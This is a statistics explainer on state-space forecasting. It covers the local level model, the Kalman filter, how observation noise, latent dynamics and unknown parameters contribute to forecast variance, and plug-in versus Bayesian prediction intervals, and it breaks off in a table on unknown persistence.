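# Forecasting with state-space models: how observation noise, latent dynamics and unknown parameters each contribute to forecast uncertainty

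## State-space models, plug-in forecasts and Bayesian forecasts

A state-space model describes a time series as imperfect measurements of a hidden quantity, the latent state, that changes over time. One equation governs how the state moves from each period to the next, and a second links each observation to the state. Forecasters use these models for inflation, electricity demand, fish stocks and much else, and they usually want a range as well as a single number. How wide that range should be depends on the measurement error, how much the data reveal about the current state, the shocks that will hit the state before the forecast date, and how accurately the constants in the equations are known.

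State-space models came out of engineering. Rudolf Kalman published the central algorithm in 1960, and *A guide to state-space modeling of ecological time series* (Auger-Méthé, Newman and colleagues, 2020) describes how the Apollo programme used it to correct a spacecraft's course to the moon from inaccurate readings of its position. Flight engineers knew the planned speed and direction in advance, but an ecologist following a tagged animal has to estimate such parameters from the same data used to estimate the animal's track. Most statistical forecasting also requires estimating parameters from the data.

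### The local level model

Suppose a wildlife agency counts a herd from the air once a year. The observers miss some animals and count others twice, so the count differs from the true size of the herd. The herd also changes between surveys, through births and deaths. The simplest state-space model of this situation is

$$y_t = \mu_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \varepsilon_t \sim N(0, \sigma_\varepsilon^2)$$

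$$\mu_t = \mu_{t-1} + \eta_t, \qquad \eta_t \sim N(0, \sigma_\eta^2)$$

Here $y_t$ is the count in year $t$ and $\mu_t$ is the true, unobserved size of the herd. The term $\varepsilon_t$ is observation noise, the random error in that year's count, and $\eta_t$ is process noise, the random change in the herd's size since the year before. $N(0, \sigma^2)$ is a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The two noise terms are independent of each other and from year to year.

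Process noise carries forward into later years, but observation noise does not. If a hard winter kills fifty animals, next year's herd and every herd after it start from fifty fewer, whereas overlooking fifty animals this year has no effect on next year's count. The ratio of process variance to observation variance, $q = \sigma_\eta^2 / \sigma_\varepsilon^2$, is called the signal-to-noise ratio. When $q$ is small, a sudden jump in the counts is probably a miscount and should have little effect on the forecast, but when $q$ is large the jump is probably real.

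This is the local level model, also commonly called the random walk plus noise model (Commandeur and Koopman, 2007, *An Introduction to State Space Time Series Analysis*). A random walk is a series that takes an independent random step each period.

Applied studies add to this model. *Rare and common vertebrates span a wide spectrum of population trends*, a study of abundance records from many wild populations, includes a constant yearly drift in the state equation, so that a population can tend to rise or fall. The assumption that observation noise averages zero may not hold. Field counts can be wrong through systematic bias as well as sampling error, as *Improving inference for nonlinear state‐space models of animal population dynamics* points out, and most analyses of a single annual survey assume that the bias cancels out. If the agency misses about two hundred animals every year, its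 forecasts of next year's count can still be good, but its forecasts of the herd's size will be about two hundred too low, and the counts alone would not reveal the error.

The general linear model replaces the single hidden number with a list of them, and the constants with matrices:

$$y_t = Z\alpha_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \alpha_t = T\alpha_{t-1} + \eta_t, \qquad \varepsilon_t \sim N(0, H), \qquad \eta_t \sim N(0, Q)$$

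The vector $\alpha_t$ holds the states. $Z$ converts them into the expected observation, $T$ carries them forward one period, and $H$ and $Q$ hold the variances of the observation noise and the process noise. The local level model is the case where $Z$ and $T$ both equal 1. In *Understanding the Kalman Filter*, Meinhold and Singpurwalla give the example of a satellite whose states are its position and speed. Tracking stations measure distances and angles, $T$ describes the physics of the orbit, and the process noise accounts for departures from that physics, such as those caused by unevenness in the earth's gravity.

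Many systems do not fit the linear form. For example, Auger-Méthé and colleagues describe models of North American duck populations in which growth slows as numbers rise, which makes the state equation nonlinear. Such models still have states, parameters and two kinds of noise, but the exact calculations below do not apply to them.

### The Kalman filter

The Kalman filter is the procedure that tracks the hidden state as observations arrive. For a linear model with normally distributed noise and known parameters, it gives the exact mean and variance of the state at every step. Each cycle has three parts:

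1. Predict the state, and from it the next observation, using the state equation.
2. Compare the prediction with the observation when it arrives. The difference is the forecast error, or innovation.
3. Correct the estimate of the state by some fraction of that error.

The fraction moves closer to one as the prediction becomes less certain or the measurement more precise. In the local level model, it equals the variance of the predicted state divided by the sum of that variance and the observation-noise variance.

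Petris, Petrone and Campagnoli (2007), in *Dynamic Linear Models with R*, give a small example of estimating an object's unknown position. The first guess is 1, with variance 2, and the instrument has an error variance of 0.5. The first reading is 1.3, so the forecast error is 0.3. The filter adds 80 per cent of this error to the estimate, which raises it to 1.24 and cuts its variance to 0.4. A second reading, of 1.2, brings the estimate to 1.222 and the variance to 0.222.

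Then the object starts to move, at a nominal speed of 4.5 per period plus a random shock with variance 0.9. The predicted position is 5.722, and the prediction variance rises to 1.122. Because the earlier readings are less informative about the new position, the filter will correct by 69 per cent of the forecast error at the third reading, up from 44 per cent at the second.

In the local level model, the filter's corrections amount to a form of exponential smoothing, a forecasting rule that many practitioners use without any model in mind. Meinhold and Singpurwalla take an observation-noise variance of 2, a process-noise variance of 1 and a starting variance of 1 for the state. The filter then corrects its estimate by half of each forecast error, so the newest observation gets a weight of one half, the one before it a quarter, and so on, halving each time.

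### What a longer record can reduce

State-estimation variance is the variance of the present state given the data so far and fixed parameters. If the state never moved, more readings would drive this variance toward zero. For example, a hundred readings of a motionless object with the instrument above would leave a variance of about 0.005. When the state moves, a longer record usually reduces the variance at first and then stops reducing it. In the example from Meinhold and Singpurwalla, the variance is 1 after the first observation and still 1 after the thousandth, because each new observation removes exactly as much uncertainty as the latest shock added.

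More years of data cannot reduce future noise, because next year's count will contain a new counting error and chance will still affect the size of next year's herd. The agency could lower the observation-noise variance by flying more survey routes, which changes how it measures, but not by continuing the old survey for another decade.

Parameters are the fixed unknown constants of the model. In the local level model they are the two variances, and larger models also have parameters such as drift and persistence, the degree to which the state carries over from one period to the next. Auger-Méthé and colleagues explain that, under standard conditions, parameter estimates approach the true values as the series grows, because every added year brings information about the same few constants. A longer series does not improve state estimates in the same way, because every added year also brings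 a new state to estimate.

### Two forecasts from one model

Let $\theta$ denote all the parameters. The likelihood is the probability density of the observed data, read as a function of $\theta$. For linear models with normal noise, the Kalman filter runs through the series at any given $\theta$ and computes the density of each observation given the earlier ones. The likelihood is the product of these densities, and the maximum likelihood estimate, $\hat\theta$, is the value of $\theta$ that maximizes it.

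A Bayesian analysis represents uncertainty about $\theta$ with a probability distribution. The prior is this distribution before observing the data. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the likelihood to give the posterior, which is the distribution after observing the data.

The plug-in forecast inserts the estimate into the model as if it were the truth:

$$p(y_{\text{future}} \mid \text{data}, \hat\theta)$$

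The posterior predictive distribution averages over all values of $\theta$, in proportion to their posterior probability:

$$p(y_{\text{future}} \mid \text{data}) = \int p(y_{\text{future}} \mid \text{data}, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid \text{data})\, d\theta$$

Both forecasts allow for observation noise, future process noise and uncertainty about the present state, because the density inside the integral averages over the hidden states. They differ only in how they treat the parameters. A forecaster can compute the integral by simulation, drawing a value of $\theta$ from the posterior, then drawing a future observation from the model with that $\theta$, and repeating this many times. The pooled draws follow the posterior predictive distribution.

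Petris and colleagues fit the local level model to annual precipitation at Lake Superior from 1900 onwards. Maximum likelihood puts the observation-noise variance at 9.47 and the process-noise variance at 0.12, so $q$ is about 0.013. The standard error of the process-noise variance is 0.10, nearly as large as the estimate, and the two variances are often hard to separate in short or noisy series. Values of 0.02 and 0.22 are each one standard error from the estimate, and they imply different amounts of movement in the level over the coming decades. A plug-in forecast ignores this uncertainty because it uses only 0.12. A Bayesian forecast includes it by mixing the forecasts from all possible values, weighted by their posterior probability.

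Petris and colleagues call the plug-in approach customary but object that it does not properly account for uncertainty about the parameters. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, is less concerned. Plug-in intervals tend to be too narrow, but the effect of parameter uncertainty shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of observations, and Chatfield expects uncertainty about the form of the model to matter more. The exception is series of fewer than about 50 observations (many annual series are this short), particularly when the model has many parameters and the forecast reaches far ahead.

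A Bayesian forecast requires a prior distribution for the parameters, but assigning probabilities to parameters with no clear physical meaning is open to dispute. Petris and colleagues respond with the statistician Bruno de Finetti's argument that only observable facts can have probabilities. On this view, parameters are a device for building a forecast distribution, and a forecaster should choose a prior based on what it implies for the observations.

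### Intervals and coverage

A predictive interval is a range meant to contain a future observation with a stated probability. When the forecast distribution is normal, the 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the forecast.

A forecaster may also want an interval for the future state rather than the future observation, and it is easy to report one when the reader expects the other. In the moving-object example, the predicted position at the third period has variance 1.122, which gives a 95 per cent interval from about 3.6 to 7.8. The third reading will also contain measurement error, so its variance is 1.622 and its interval runs from about 3.2 to 8.2. A manager setting a hunting quota for the herd cares about the number of animals and needs the interval for the state. Someone judging whether next year's count is surprising needs the wider interval for the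 observation.

Both kinds of forecast interval differ from a confidence interval for a mean. Chatfield reserves the term confidence interval for a fixed but unknown parameter, whereas a future value is still random at the time of the forecast. The difference in width between a forecast interval and a confidence interval grows with the amount of data. After the hundred readings of the motionless object, the variance for its position, which is estimated by the mean of the readings, is about 0.005. The variance for the next single reading is about 0.505, and it can never fall below the instrument's noise variance of 0.5.

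Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals. If a forecaster issues a hundred 95 per cent intervals and only 85 contain the outcome, the intervals are probably too narrow. Intervals can achieve high coverage just by being very wide, so a fair comparison of two methods includes width as well. The stated probability applies to each forecast separately. Chatfield warns that with separate 95 per cent intervals for each month of a year, the chance that at least one month falls outside its interval is much greater than 5 per cent. It would be 46 per cent if the misses were independent.

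Checking coverage requires observed outcomes, which are usually unavailable for the state. The agency will learn next year's count but never the exact size of the herd. Researchers can therefore use past surveys to test intervals for counts, but testing intervals for herd size generally requires simulated data, in which the researcher has generated the true state.

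## Forecast variance when the parameters are known

If the wildlife agency knew both noise variances of the local level model exactly, it could calculate the width of every forecast interval before flying any surveys. A surprising count moves the centre of the next interval but does not change its width. Rodriguez and Ruiz (2010), in *Bootstrap Prediction Mean Squared Errors of Unobserved States*, note that this holds for any linear model whose matrices do not depend on the observations.

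### The variance recursion

All variances below are in units of the observation-noise variance, so $\sigma_\varepsilon^2 = 1$ and $\sigma_\eta^2 = q$. Let $P_t$ be the variance of the herd's size in year $t$ just before that year's count arrives, and let $C_t$, the state-estimation variance, be the variance just after.

Before the count arrives, the agency has a prediction with variance $P_t$. The count is a second, independent piece of evidence about the same herd, with variance 1. When the distributions are normal, the reciprocals of the variances add:

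$$\frac{1}{C_t} = \frac{1}{P_t} + 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad C_t = \frac{P_t}{P_t + 1}$$

The herd then changes by a random amount with variance $q$ before the next survey, which gives

$$P_{t+1} = C_t + q = \frac{P_t}{P_t + 1} + q$$

Koopman (2016), in *Local Level Model*, starts the recursion with a variance ten million times the observation-noise variance, which effectively assumes no prior knowledge of the level. With $q = 0.25$, the state-estimation variance after each of the first six counts is then 1.000, 0.556, 0.446, 0.410, 0.398 and 0.393.

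These values are approaching a limit. In the steady state $P_{t+1}$ equals $P_t$, and replacing both with $P$ gives a quadratic equation:

$$P^2 - qP - q = 0, \qquad P = \frac{q + \sqrt{q^2 + 4q}}{2}$$

For $q = 0.25$, $P$ is 0.640 and the state-estimation variance, $P - q$, is 0.390. The fraction of each forecast error that the filter adds to its estimate is $P/(P+1)$, which is also 0.390.

The variance settles faster when $q$ is larger. Near the limit, each new count removes about 63 per cent of the remaining gap between the variance and its limit when $q$ is 0.25, but only about 18 per cent when $q$ is 0.01. A long record is therefore more useful when the state moves slowly, because old counts still carry information about the present.

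Rodriguez and Ruiz checked the filter's variances by simulation, with an observation-noise variance of 1 and $q = 0.25$. They generated 1,000 series at each of three lengths (40, 100 and 500 observations) and gave the filter the true parameters. At every length, the filter's variance matched the average squared error in the level almost exactly.

They also tried a model in which the interval's width does depend on the data. The observation-noise variance in each period was 0.67 plus 0.2 times the square of the previous forecast error, so it was 0.67 after a perfect forecast and 2.47 after an error of 3. The filter's variances were still accurate, but nobody could have calculated them before seeing the data.

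### The three parts

Let $T$ be the year of the latest survey. The count $h$ years later will be

$$y_{T+h} = \mu_T + (\eta_{T+1} + \dots + \eta_{T+h}) + \varepsilon_{T+h}$$

The agency knows the present size of the herd, $\mu_T$, with variance $P - q$. Each of the $h$ shocks still to come has variance $q$, and the future count will contain one counting error, with variance 1. All of these are independent of each other, so their variances add:

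$$V(h) = (P - q) + hq + 1$$

The first term comes from uncertainty about the present state, the second from future process noise and the third from observation noise. Estimating the parameters would add another term. For $q = 0.25$, the formula gives the following values.

| Years ahead | Total variance | Observation noise | Present state | Future shocks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
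| 1 | 1.640 | 61% | 24% | 15% | ±2.51 |
| 4 | 2.390 | 42% | 16% | 42% | ±3.03 |
| 10 | 3.890 | 26% | 10% | 64% | ±3.87 |
| 40 | 11.390 | 9% | 3% | 88% | ±6.61 |

The interval widens more slowly than the variance grows, because its width is proportional to the standard deviation. From one to ten years ahead, the variance more than doubles, but the interval widens by only 54 per cent.

Future shocks contribute more variance than observation noise when $h$ exceeds $1/q$, which is four years in this example. For precipitation at Lake Superior, where $q$ is about 0.013, the crossover would come after 79 years if that value were exact. Ten years ahead, observation noise would make up 81 per cent of the forecast variance, uncertainty about the current level 9 per cent and future shocks 10 per cent. Knowing the current level perfectly would narrow the ten-year interval by less than 5 per cent.

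### Two effects of observation noise

Counting errors do not carry forward, so the only counting error in a forecast of the count in ten years is the one the observers will make in year ten. The last term in the formula is therefore 1 at every horizon.

The answer changes if the agency wants to forecast the total of the next ten counts. That total will contain ten separate counting errors, with a combined variance of 10. In the average of the ten counts, the errors partly cancel and contribute a variance of only 0.1.

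Observation noise also has an indirect effect, because noisier past counts make the estimate of the herd's present size less precise. When $q$ is small, the state-estimation variance in the original units is roughly $\sigma_\eta \sigma_\varepsilon$, the product of the two standard deviations. Calling this term "uncertainty about the state" can therefore hide that poor measurement causes much of it.

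Better measurement reduces both the observation-noise variance and the state-estimation variance. If the agency flies four times as many survey routes and this cuts the observation-noise variance from 1 to 0.25, while the process-noise variance stays at 0.25, the ratio $q$ rises to 1 and the state-estimation variance falls from 0.390 to 0.155. The forecast variance for next year's count then drops from 1.640 to 0.655, a cut of 60 per cent. Most of this reduction comes from the smaller error in the future count, and about a quarter comes from a more accurate estimate of the present herd size.

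The same improvement cuts the variance of the ten-year forecast by only 25 per cent, because the future shocks are as large as before. Forecasts of the herd's size improve even less, because they do not include the error in the future count. Their variance falls by 37 per cent one year ahead and by 8 per cent ten years ahead.

### Growth with the forecast horizon

The random walk is only one possible state equation, and the choice of state equation matters most for distant forecasts. A more general form multiplies the state by a constant each period:

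$$\mu_t = \varphi \mu_{t-1} + \eta_t$$

Let $v_h$ be the variance of the state $h$ periods ahead, so that $v_0$ is the state-estimation variance. Each period multiplies the variance carried over from the previous one by $\varphi^2$ and adds a new shock:

$$v_h = \varphi^2 v_{h-1} + q$$

The variance of a future observation is $v_h + 1$. Dietze (2017), in *Prediction in ecology*, derives an approximate version of this equation for nonlinear models. This version replaces $\varphi$ with the slope of the state equation and adds terms for parameters and for external drivers such as the weather.

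**Stationary state.** If $\varphi$ lies between −1 and 1, the state tends to return to its average, so the effect of each shock fades. The variance contributed by error in the present state shrinks by a factor of $\varphi^2$ each period, and the variance contributed by future shocks rises towards a limit of $q/(1-\varphi^2)$. With $\varphi = 0.8$ and $q = 0.25$, the total forecast variance is 1.448 one period ahead, 1.690 ten periods ahead and never more than 1.694.

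Pollock shows in *Forecasting* that, for stationary series in general, the error variance of the best forecast rises towards the variance of the series itself as the forecast horizon grows. In the limit, the forecast is just the long-run average, and recent data no longer improve it. Dietze similarly defines the limit of predictability as the horizon at which a forecast does no better than chance.

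If $\varphi = 1$, the state follows a random walk and disturbances never fade. The error in the present state therefore stays the same size at every horizon, and the shocks add $q$ to the forecast variance each period without limit. One period ahead, the random walk's forecast variance is 1.640, slightly larger than the stationary model's 1.448. Ten periods ahead, it is 3.890, compared with 1.690. Two models that look almost equally good at short range can therefore give very different forecast intervals at long range.

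Using the wrong model also affects the point forecast. In *Forecasting and Signal Extraction with Misspecified Models*, Proietti considers a forecaster who applies the local level model to a stationary series and chooses the smoothing weight on the latest observation that works best at a given horizon. As the horizon grows, this weight shrinks towards zero and the forecast approaches the simple average of past observations.

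**Random-walk slope.** Many economic series have a trend whose growth rate drifts over time. The local linear trend model has two hidden states, a level and a slope:

$$\mu_{t+1} = \mu_t + \beta_t + \eta_t, \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t + \zeta_t$$

A shock to the slope changes the level by the same amount in every later period, so its effect on the level keeps growing. Over $h$ periods, the slope shocks contribute

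$$\sigma_\zeta^2 \, \frac{h(h-1)(2h-1)}{6}$$

which is close to $\sigma_\zeta^2 h^3/3$ when $h$ is large. A slope-shock variance of 0.01 sounds negligible next to an observation-noise variance of 1. It contributes nothing one period ahead, but 2.85 at ten periods and 24.7 at twenty. Uncertainty about the present slope matters more with distance too, because an error in the slope is multiplied by $h$ and its variance by $h^2$. In this model, then, the contribution of the present state is no longer constant.

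**Unstable dynamics.** If $|\varphi| > 1$, every error grows exponentially. Dietze's example is weather forecasting, where small errors in the estimated state of the atmosphere grow so fast that meteorologists treat forecasting mainly as a problem of measuring initial conditions. Weather services collect enormous amounts of data every day, mostly to reduce those errors.

Dietze writes that uncertainty about the initial state quickly comes to dominate all other terms in an unstable system. In the linear model, the instability amplifies early shocks as well as the initial error, so the initial error dominates only if the shocks are comparatively small. With $\varphi = 1.2$ and $q = 0.25$, the forecast variance ten periods ahead is about 40.9. The initial error accounts for 46 per cent of it and the later shocks for 52 per cent, and these proportions hardly change at longer horizons. Dietze's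 claim also holds if "initial" means everything carried over from the previous period, including earlier shocks.

Chaotic populations may be rare. Some epidemic diseases appear chaotic or go through unstable periods, but Dietze points out that a truly chaotic population would crash often and run a high risk of extinction. His working hypothesis is that forecasters cannot ignore the other sources of uncertainty in most ecological forecasts. Studies can test this by measuring how much each source contributes to the uncertainty in real forecasts.

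### The same forecasts from different models

The percentages in the table above depend on how the forecaster writes the model down. An ARIMA(0,1,1) model (the letters stand for autoregressive integrated moving average) has no hidden state at all. It makes each change in the series the sum of a new shock and a fixed multiple of the previous one:

$$y_t - y_{t-1} = e_t + \theta e_{t-1}$$

In the local level model, the yearly changes in the count have variance $q + 2$. Neighbouring changes have covariance −1, because an overcount raises one change and lowers the next, and changes further apart are uncorrelated. The ARIMA model produces the same pattern, and Koopman matches the two to obtain

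$$\theta = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{q^2 + 4q} - 2 - q\right)$$

For $q = 0.25$, $\theta$ is −0.610 and the shocks $e_t$ have variance 1.640, the same as the one-year forecast variance above. In Proietti's formula for longer horizons, the last shock has weight 1 and each earlier future shock has weight $1 + \theta$, or 0.390. The variance ten years ahead is therefore $1.640 + 9 \times 0.390^2 \times 1.640$, which is again 3.890. The two models assign the same probabilities to every possible series of changes, so no set of counts could be evidence for one over the other.

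Exponential smoothing has a state-space form of its own that gives these forecasts too. Forecasters call it the single-source or innovations form, because one error drives both equations:

$$y_t = \ell_{t-1} + e_t, \qquad \ell_t = \ell_{t-1} + \alpha e_t$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the level and $\alpha = 1 + \theta = 0.390$. The local level model is a multiple-source form, with separate errors for the observation and the state.

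In the single-source form, someone who knows $\alpha$ and the starting level can calculate every later level exactly from the data. If the starting level is wrong, the error is multiplied by 0.61 each period, so less than 1 per cent remains after ten periods. Snyder, Ord and Koehler (1997), in *Prediction Intervals for ARIMA Models*, show that the state-estimation variance converges to zero for all models of this kind that meet the standard invertibility condition, which in this example requires $\alpha$ to lie between 0 and 2.

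The split also depends on how the shocks are dated. In their 2008 textbook chapter *Conventional State Space Models*, Hyndman, Koehler, Ord and Snyder write the local level model so that each observation depends on the level at the end of the previous period. The latest level therefore already includes the shock that first appears in the next observation, which moves 0.25 from future shocks to the present state. Ten periods ahead, the three forms divide the same total as follows.

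| Form | Error in the target observation | Present state | Future shocks to the level | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local level | 1.000 | 0.390 | 2.500 | 3.890 |
| Local level, previous period's level | 1.000 | 0.640 | 2.250 | 3.890 |
| Single-source | 1.640 | 0.000 | 2.250 | 3.890 |

All three forms give the same total forecast variance, which grows by 0.25 with each additional period, but they divide the one-period variance of 1.640 differently.

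OTexts' *Innovations state space models for exponential smoothing* describes two models for each smoothing method, one with additive errors and one with multiplicative errors. With the same smoothing weights, the two models produce identical point forecasts but different prediction intervals.

The single-source form is also more general. The textbook chapter shows that any linear multiple-source model with normal errors has a single-source equivalent, but the reverse is false. For example, a single-source model with $\alpha$ above 1 can describe a series in which a rise tends to follow a rise, but the multiple-source local level model cannot, because its neighbouring changes are never positively correlated.

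### Which parts are real

The two variances in the local level model can be estimated separately only because the model assumes that observation noise and process noise are independent. Under that assumption, the variance of the changes in the series and the covariance between neighbouring changes determine both variances. If the two kinds of noise may be correlated, their correlation is a third unknown, and those two quantities are not enough to determine all three. Proietti (2019), in *Predictability, Real Time Estimation, and the Formulation of Unobserved Components Models*, studies this problem for a wider class of models. The forecasts and the current estimate of the state are the same whatever the correlation, but except in special cases the data do not determine how reliable that estimate of the state is.

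Casals, Sotoca and Jerez found the same contrast in *Single and multiple error state-space models for signal extraction*, where they estimated hidden components from two equivalent models. The estimated components were very similar, but their variances differed drastically. They recommend the single-source form for computing the likelihood and for seasonal adjustment, and the multiple-source form for estimating a trend.

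Others object more strongly to the single-source form. Koopman and Bos (2002), in *Time series models with a common stochastic variance*, report that Harvey and Koopman (2000), in *Signal extraction and the formulation of unobserved components models*, consider it inappropriate for estimating hidden components. One practical difference is what later counts add to the estimate of an earlier level. In the local level model with $q = 0.25$, many years of later counts would lower the variance of this year's herd size from 0.390 to 0.243. In the single-source form, later counts add almost nothing in a long series, because the level is already known.

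For the herd, there are good reasons outside the time series to prefer separate errors. The herd has a definite size on the day of the survey. The single-source form requires each year's miscount to be an exact multiple of that year's change in the herd, and there is no obvious reason why births and deaths would affect counting errors in this way. The agency could also measure the observation noise directly by flying two independent surveys in the same week. The herd is practically the same in both, so the variance of the difference between the two counts is twice the observation-noise variance.

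The case is weaker for precipitation at Lake Superior, because nobody can measure its underlying level, even in principle. The fitted model assigns a variance of 9.47 to observation noise, but most of this is presumably real variation between wet and dry years, which better rain gauges would not remove. A forecaster can check the total width of the intervals for such a series against later observations, but the share assigned to the present state depends on an assumption that can't be tested with the series.

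## Why averaging over unknown parameters usually widens the interval

In practice, the wildlife agency has to use the counts to estimate the noise variances and any tendency of the herd to grow. A Bayesian forecast allows for the error in these estimates, so its interval is usually wider than that of a plug-in forecast, which leaves this error out.

### The law of total variance

For given parameters $\theta$, let $m(\theta)$ be the forecast mean and $V(\theta)$ the forecast variance. In the local level model, $V(\theta)$ is the three-part total from the previous section.

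At a given $\theta$, the average of the squared future observation is $V(\theta) + m(\theta)^2$. A Bayesian forecaster averages this over the posterior. The variance of the forecast is the average square minus the square of the average:

$$\text{Var}(y \mid \text{data}) = E[V(\theta)] + E[m(\theta)^2] - \left(E[m(\theta)]\right)^2 = E[V(\theta)] + \text{Var}[m(\theta)]$$

By the law of total variance, the forecast variance is $E[V(\theta)] + \text{Var}[m(\theta)]$. The first term is the known-parameter variance averaged over the posterior, and the second measures how much the forecast mean $m(\theta)$ varies across plausible parameter values.

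The law does not mention $V(\hat\theta)$, the variance that a plug-in forecaster reports. Subtracting it from both sides gives the difference between the two forecasts:

$$\text{Var}(y \mid \text{data}) - V(\hat\theta) = \left(E[V(\theta)] - V(\hat\theta)\right) + \text{Var}[m(\theta)]$$

$\text{Var}[m(\theta)]$ is never negative, but the bracket can have either sign. The law therefore does not prove that the Bayesian variance is larger.

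Averaging over unknown parameters usually gives a larger forecast variance than plugging in a single estimate, for two reasons. The forecast mean differs between parameter values, which adds variance, and the plug-in variance is often below the posterior average, partly because many variance estimators tend to be too low. The 95 per cent interval can also be wider when the total variance is the same, because a mixture of normal distributions with different variances has heavier tails than a single normal distribution. Kuboki warns that plug-in forecasts can seriously underestimate dispersion.

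### Filter uncertainty and parameter uncertainty

Econometricians often use a similar split that comes from Hamilton (1986), in *A standard error for the estimated state vector of a state-space model*. Let $\alpha$ be the true state, $a$ the Kalman filter's estimate with the true parameters, and $\hat a$ its estimate with the estimated parameters. The error $\hat a - \alpha$ is the sum of $\hat a - a$ and $a - \alpha$. As Rodriguez and Ruiz explain, the cross-product of these two parts averages zero when the noise is normal, so

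$$E[(\hat a - \alpha)^2] = E[(\hat a - a)^2] + E[(a - \alpha)^2]$$

Hamilton calls $E[(a - \alpha)^2]$ filter uncertainty. For the present state, this is the state-estimation variance. The term $E[(\hat a - a)^2]$ is parameter uncertainty, the error from running the filter with the wrong parameter values.

Hamilton averages both terms over a distribution for the parameters, and the results closely match the two terms in the law of total variance. However, Hamilton measures the spread of $a$ around the plug-in estimate instead of the posterior mean used in the law, which makes Hamilton's total larger by the squared distance between the two.

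In some models only one of the two terms is present. *Filtering and Smoothing with Score-Driven Models* (Buccheri, Bormetti and colleagues, 2018) discusses models in which past observations reveal the state completely, as in the single-source form of exponential smoothing. If such a model is true, parameter uncertainty is the only uncertainty about the present state. The paper also uses these models to approximate models with separate noise terms, where filter uncertainty is present too. In its simulations, leaving out filter uncertainty made the intervals much too narrow.

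Parameter uncertainty is harder to define without a prior. Suppose a series follows $y_t = \beta y_{t-1} + e_t$, so the forecast is $\hat\beta$ times the latest observation. The usual calculation treats that observation as fixed when it multiplies $\hat\beta$, but as random when it helps determine $\hat\beta$. Researchers often justify this by imagining two independent series, one for estimation and one for forecasting, but they rarely have two. Beutner, Heinemann and Smeekes (2019), in *A Justification of Conditional Confidence Intervals*, offer a more realistic argument. They estimate the parameters from an early part of the sample, condition on a later part, and prove that the resulting intervals agree with the usual ones in long series. The problem does not arise in a Bayesian analysis, which treats the whole sample as fixed and the parameters as random.

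### An unknown drift

Suppose that the agency's counts are exact and that the herd follows a random walk with drift:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + c + e_t, \qquad e_t \sim N(0, 1)$$

The agency knows that the yearly shocks have variance 1, but it has to estimate the drift $c$ from 40 yearly changes. The average change has variance 1/40. With a uniform prior, the posterior for $c$ is normal, centred on the average change, also with variance 1/40.

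The herd's size $h$ years ahead is $y_T + hc$ plus $h$ new shocks. Given $c$, the forecast mean is $y_T + hc$ and the variance is $h$. The variance of the mean across values of $c$ is $h^2/40$, so the total forecast variance is

$$h + \frac{h^2}{40}$$

The known-parameter variance is $h$ whatever the drift. The whole difference between the two forecasts therefore comes from the spread of forecast means.

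| Years ahead | Plug-in variance | Bayesian variance | Extra variance | Extra width | Coverage of 95% plug-in interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.025 | 2.5% | 1% | 94.7% |
| 10 | 10 | 12.5 | 25% | 12% | 92.0% |
| 40 | 40 | 80 | 100% | 41% | 83.4% |

The extra variance grows quickly because any error in the estimated drift repeats at every step. The drift has a standard error of 0.16, and an estimate that is too high by that amount makes the forecast too high by 0.16 after one year, 1.6 after ten and 6.3 after forty. The yearly shocks are independent and partly cancel, so the standard deviation of their sum grows more slowly, from 1 after one year to 3.2 after ten and 6.3 after forty. In general, the proportional increase in variance is $h$ divided by the number of changes in the record.

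The random walk with drift is one of the few time-series models with a simple formula for including parameter uncertainty in the forecast interval, according to R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014). Software does not always use this formula. In R's forecast package, the `rwf` intervals include the uncertainty in the drift but the `Arima` intervals ignore it, so the two functions can give different intervals for the same model and data.

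### An unknown variance

Now suppose the herd never changes but the counts contain errors, so that they are independent draws from one normal distribution. The agency has ten counts and knows neither the mean nor the variance. Let $s^2$ be the sample variance, the sum of the squared deviations from the average count divided by nine. Maximum likelihood divides by ten instead, which gives $0.9s^2$. The 95 per cent plug-in interval therefore extends $1.96 \times \sqrt{0.9}\,s = 1.86s$ on either side of the average.

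The standard reference prior for this problem is uniform in the mean and proportional to $1/\sigma$ in the standard deviation. With this prior, the posterior predictive distribution is a Student's t distribution with nine degrees of freedom, and the half-width of the interval is

$$2.262 \times s\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{10}} = 2.37s$$

The Bayesian interval is 28 per cent wider. The half-width can be built up in steps:

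| Forecast distribution | Half-width of 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Normal, with the maximum likelihood variance $0.9s^2$ | 1.86$s$ |
| Normal, with the unbiased variance $s^2$ | 1.96$s$ |
| Normal, with the posterior average variance $1.29s^2$ | 2.22$s$ |
| The same, with uncertainty about the mean added | 2.33$s$ |
| Exact Student's t | 2.37$s$ |

Most of the widening comes from the variance estimate. The posterior average of the variance exceeds even the unbiased estimate, because ten counts are stronger evidence against a very small variance than against a very large one. The heavier tails add only 2 per cent to the width of the 95 per cent interval in the last step, but they would add 11 per cent to the width of a 99 per cent interval.

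The plug-in interval would contain the next count only about 89 per cent of the time. The Bayesian interval has exactly 95 per cent coverage, whatever the true mean and variance. Tian, Nordman and Meeker (2020), in *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals*, prove that prediction bounds from this prior have exact coverage for independent samples from any location-scale family of distributions, such as the normal. R. A. Fisher gave the same formula in 1935 using a method without a prior, so the wider interval does not require a Bayesian argument.

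Regression forecasts behave the same way. Siegert, Sansom and Williams (2018), in *Parameter uncertainty in forecast recalibration*, correct weather and climate forecasts by regressing past observations on past forecasts. Uncertainty about the regression coefficients raises the forecast variance, and uncertainty about the error variance changes the forecast distribution from a normal to a Student's t. They call the adjustment generally small. In a typical case, with 20 past forecasts and a new forecast one standard deviation from their average, it widens the 95 per cent interval by about 12 per cent.

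### Unknown persistence

Many parameters affect both the mean and the variance of a forecast. Cooley and Parke (1987), in *Likelihood and Other Approaches to Prediction in Dynamic Models*, studied a stationary series in which each value equals 0.9 times the previous one plus a shock with variance 1. They simulated 200 data sets, each ending at 5, and estimated the intercept and the persistence from each, with the shock variance known. They then compared plug-in forecasts with forecasts that also drew the two coefficients from their approximate sampling distribution. They regard drawing the coefficients this way as numerically very similar to a Bayesian analysis with a uniform prior.

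| Steps ahead | Standard deviation with true parameters | Plug-in | With parameter uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
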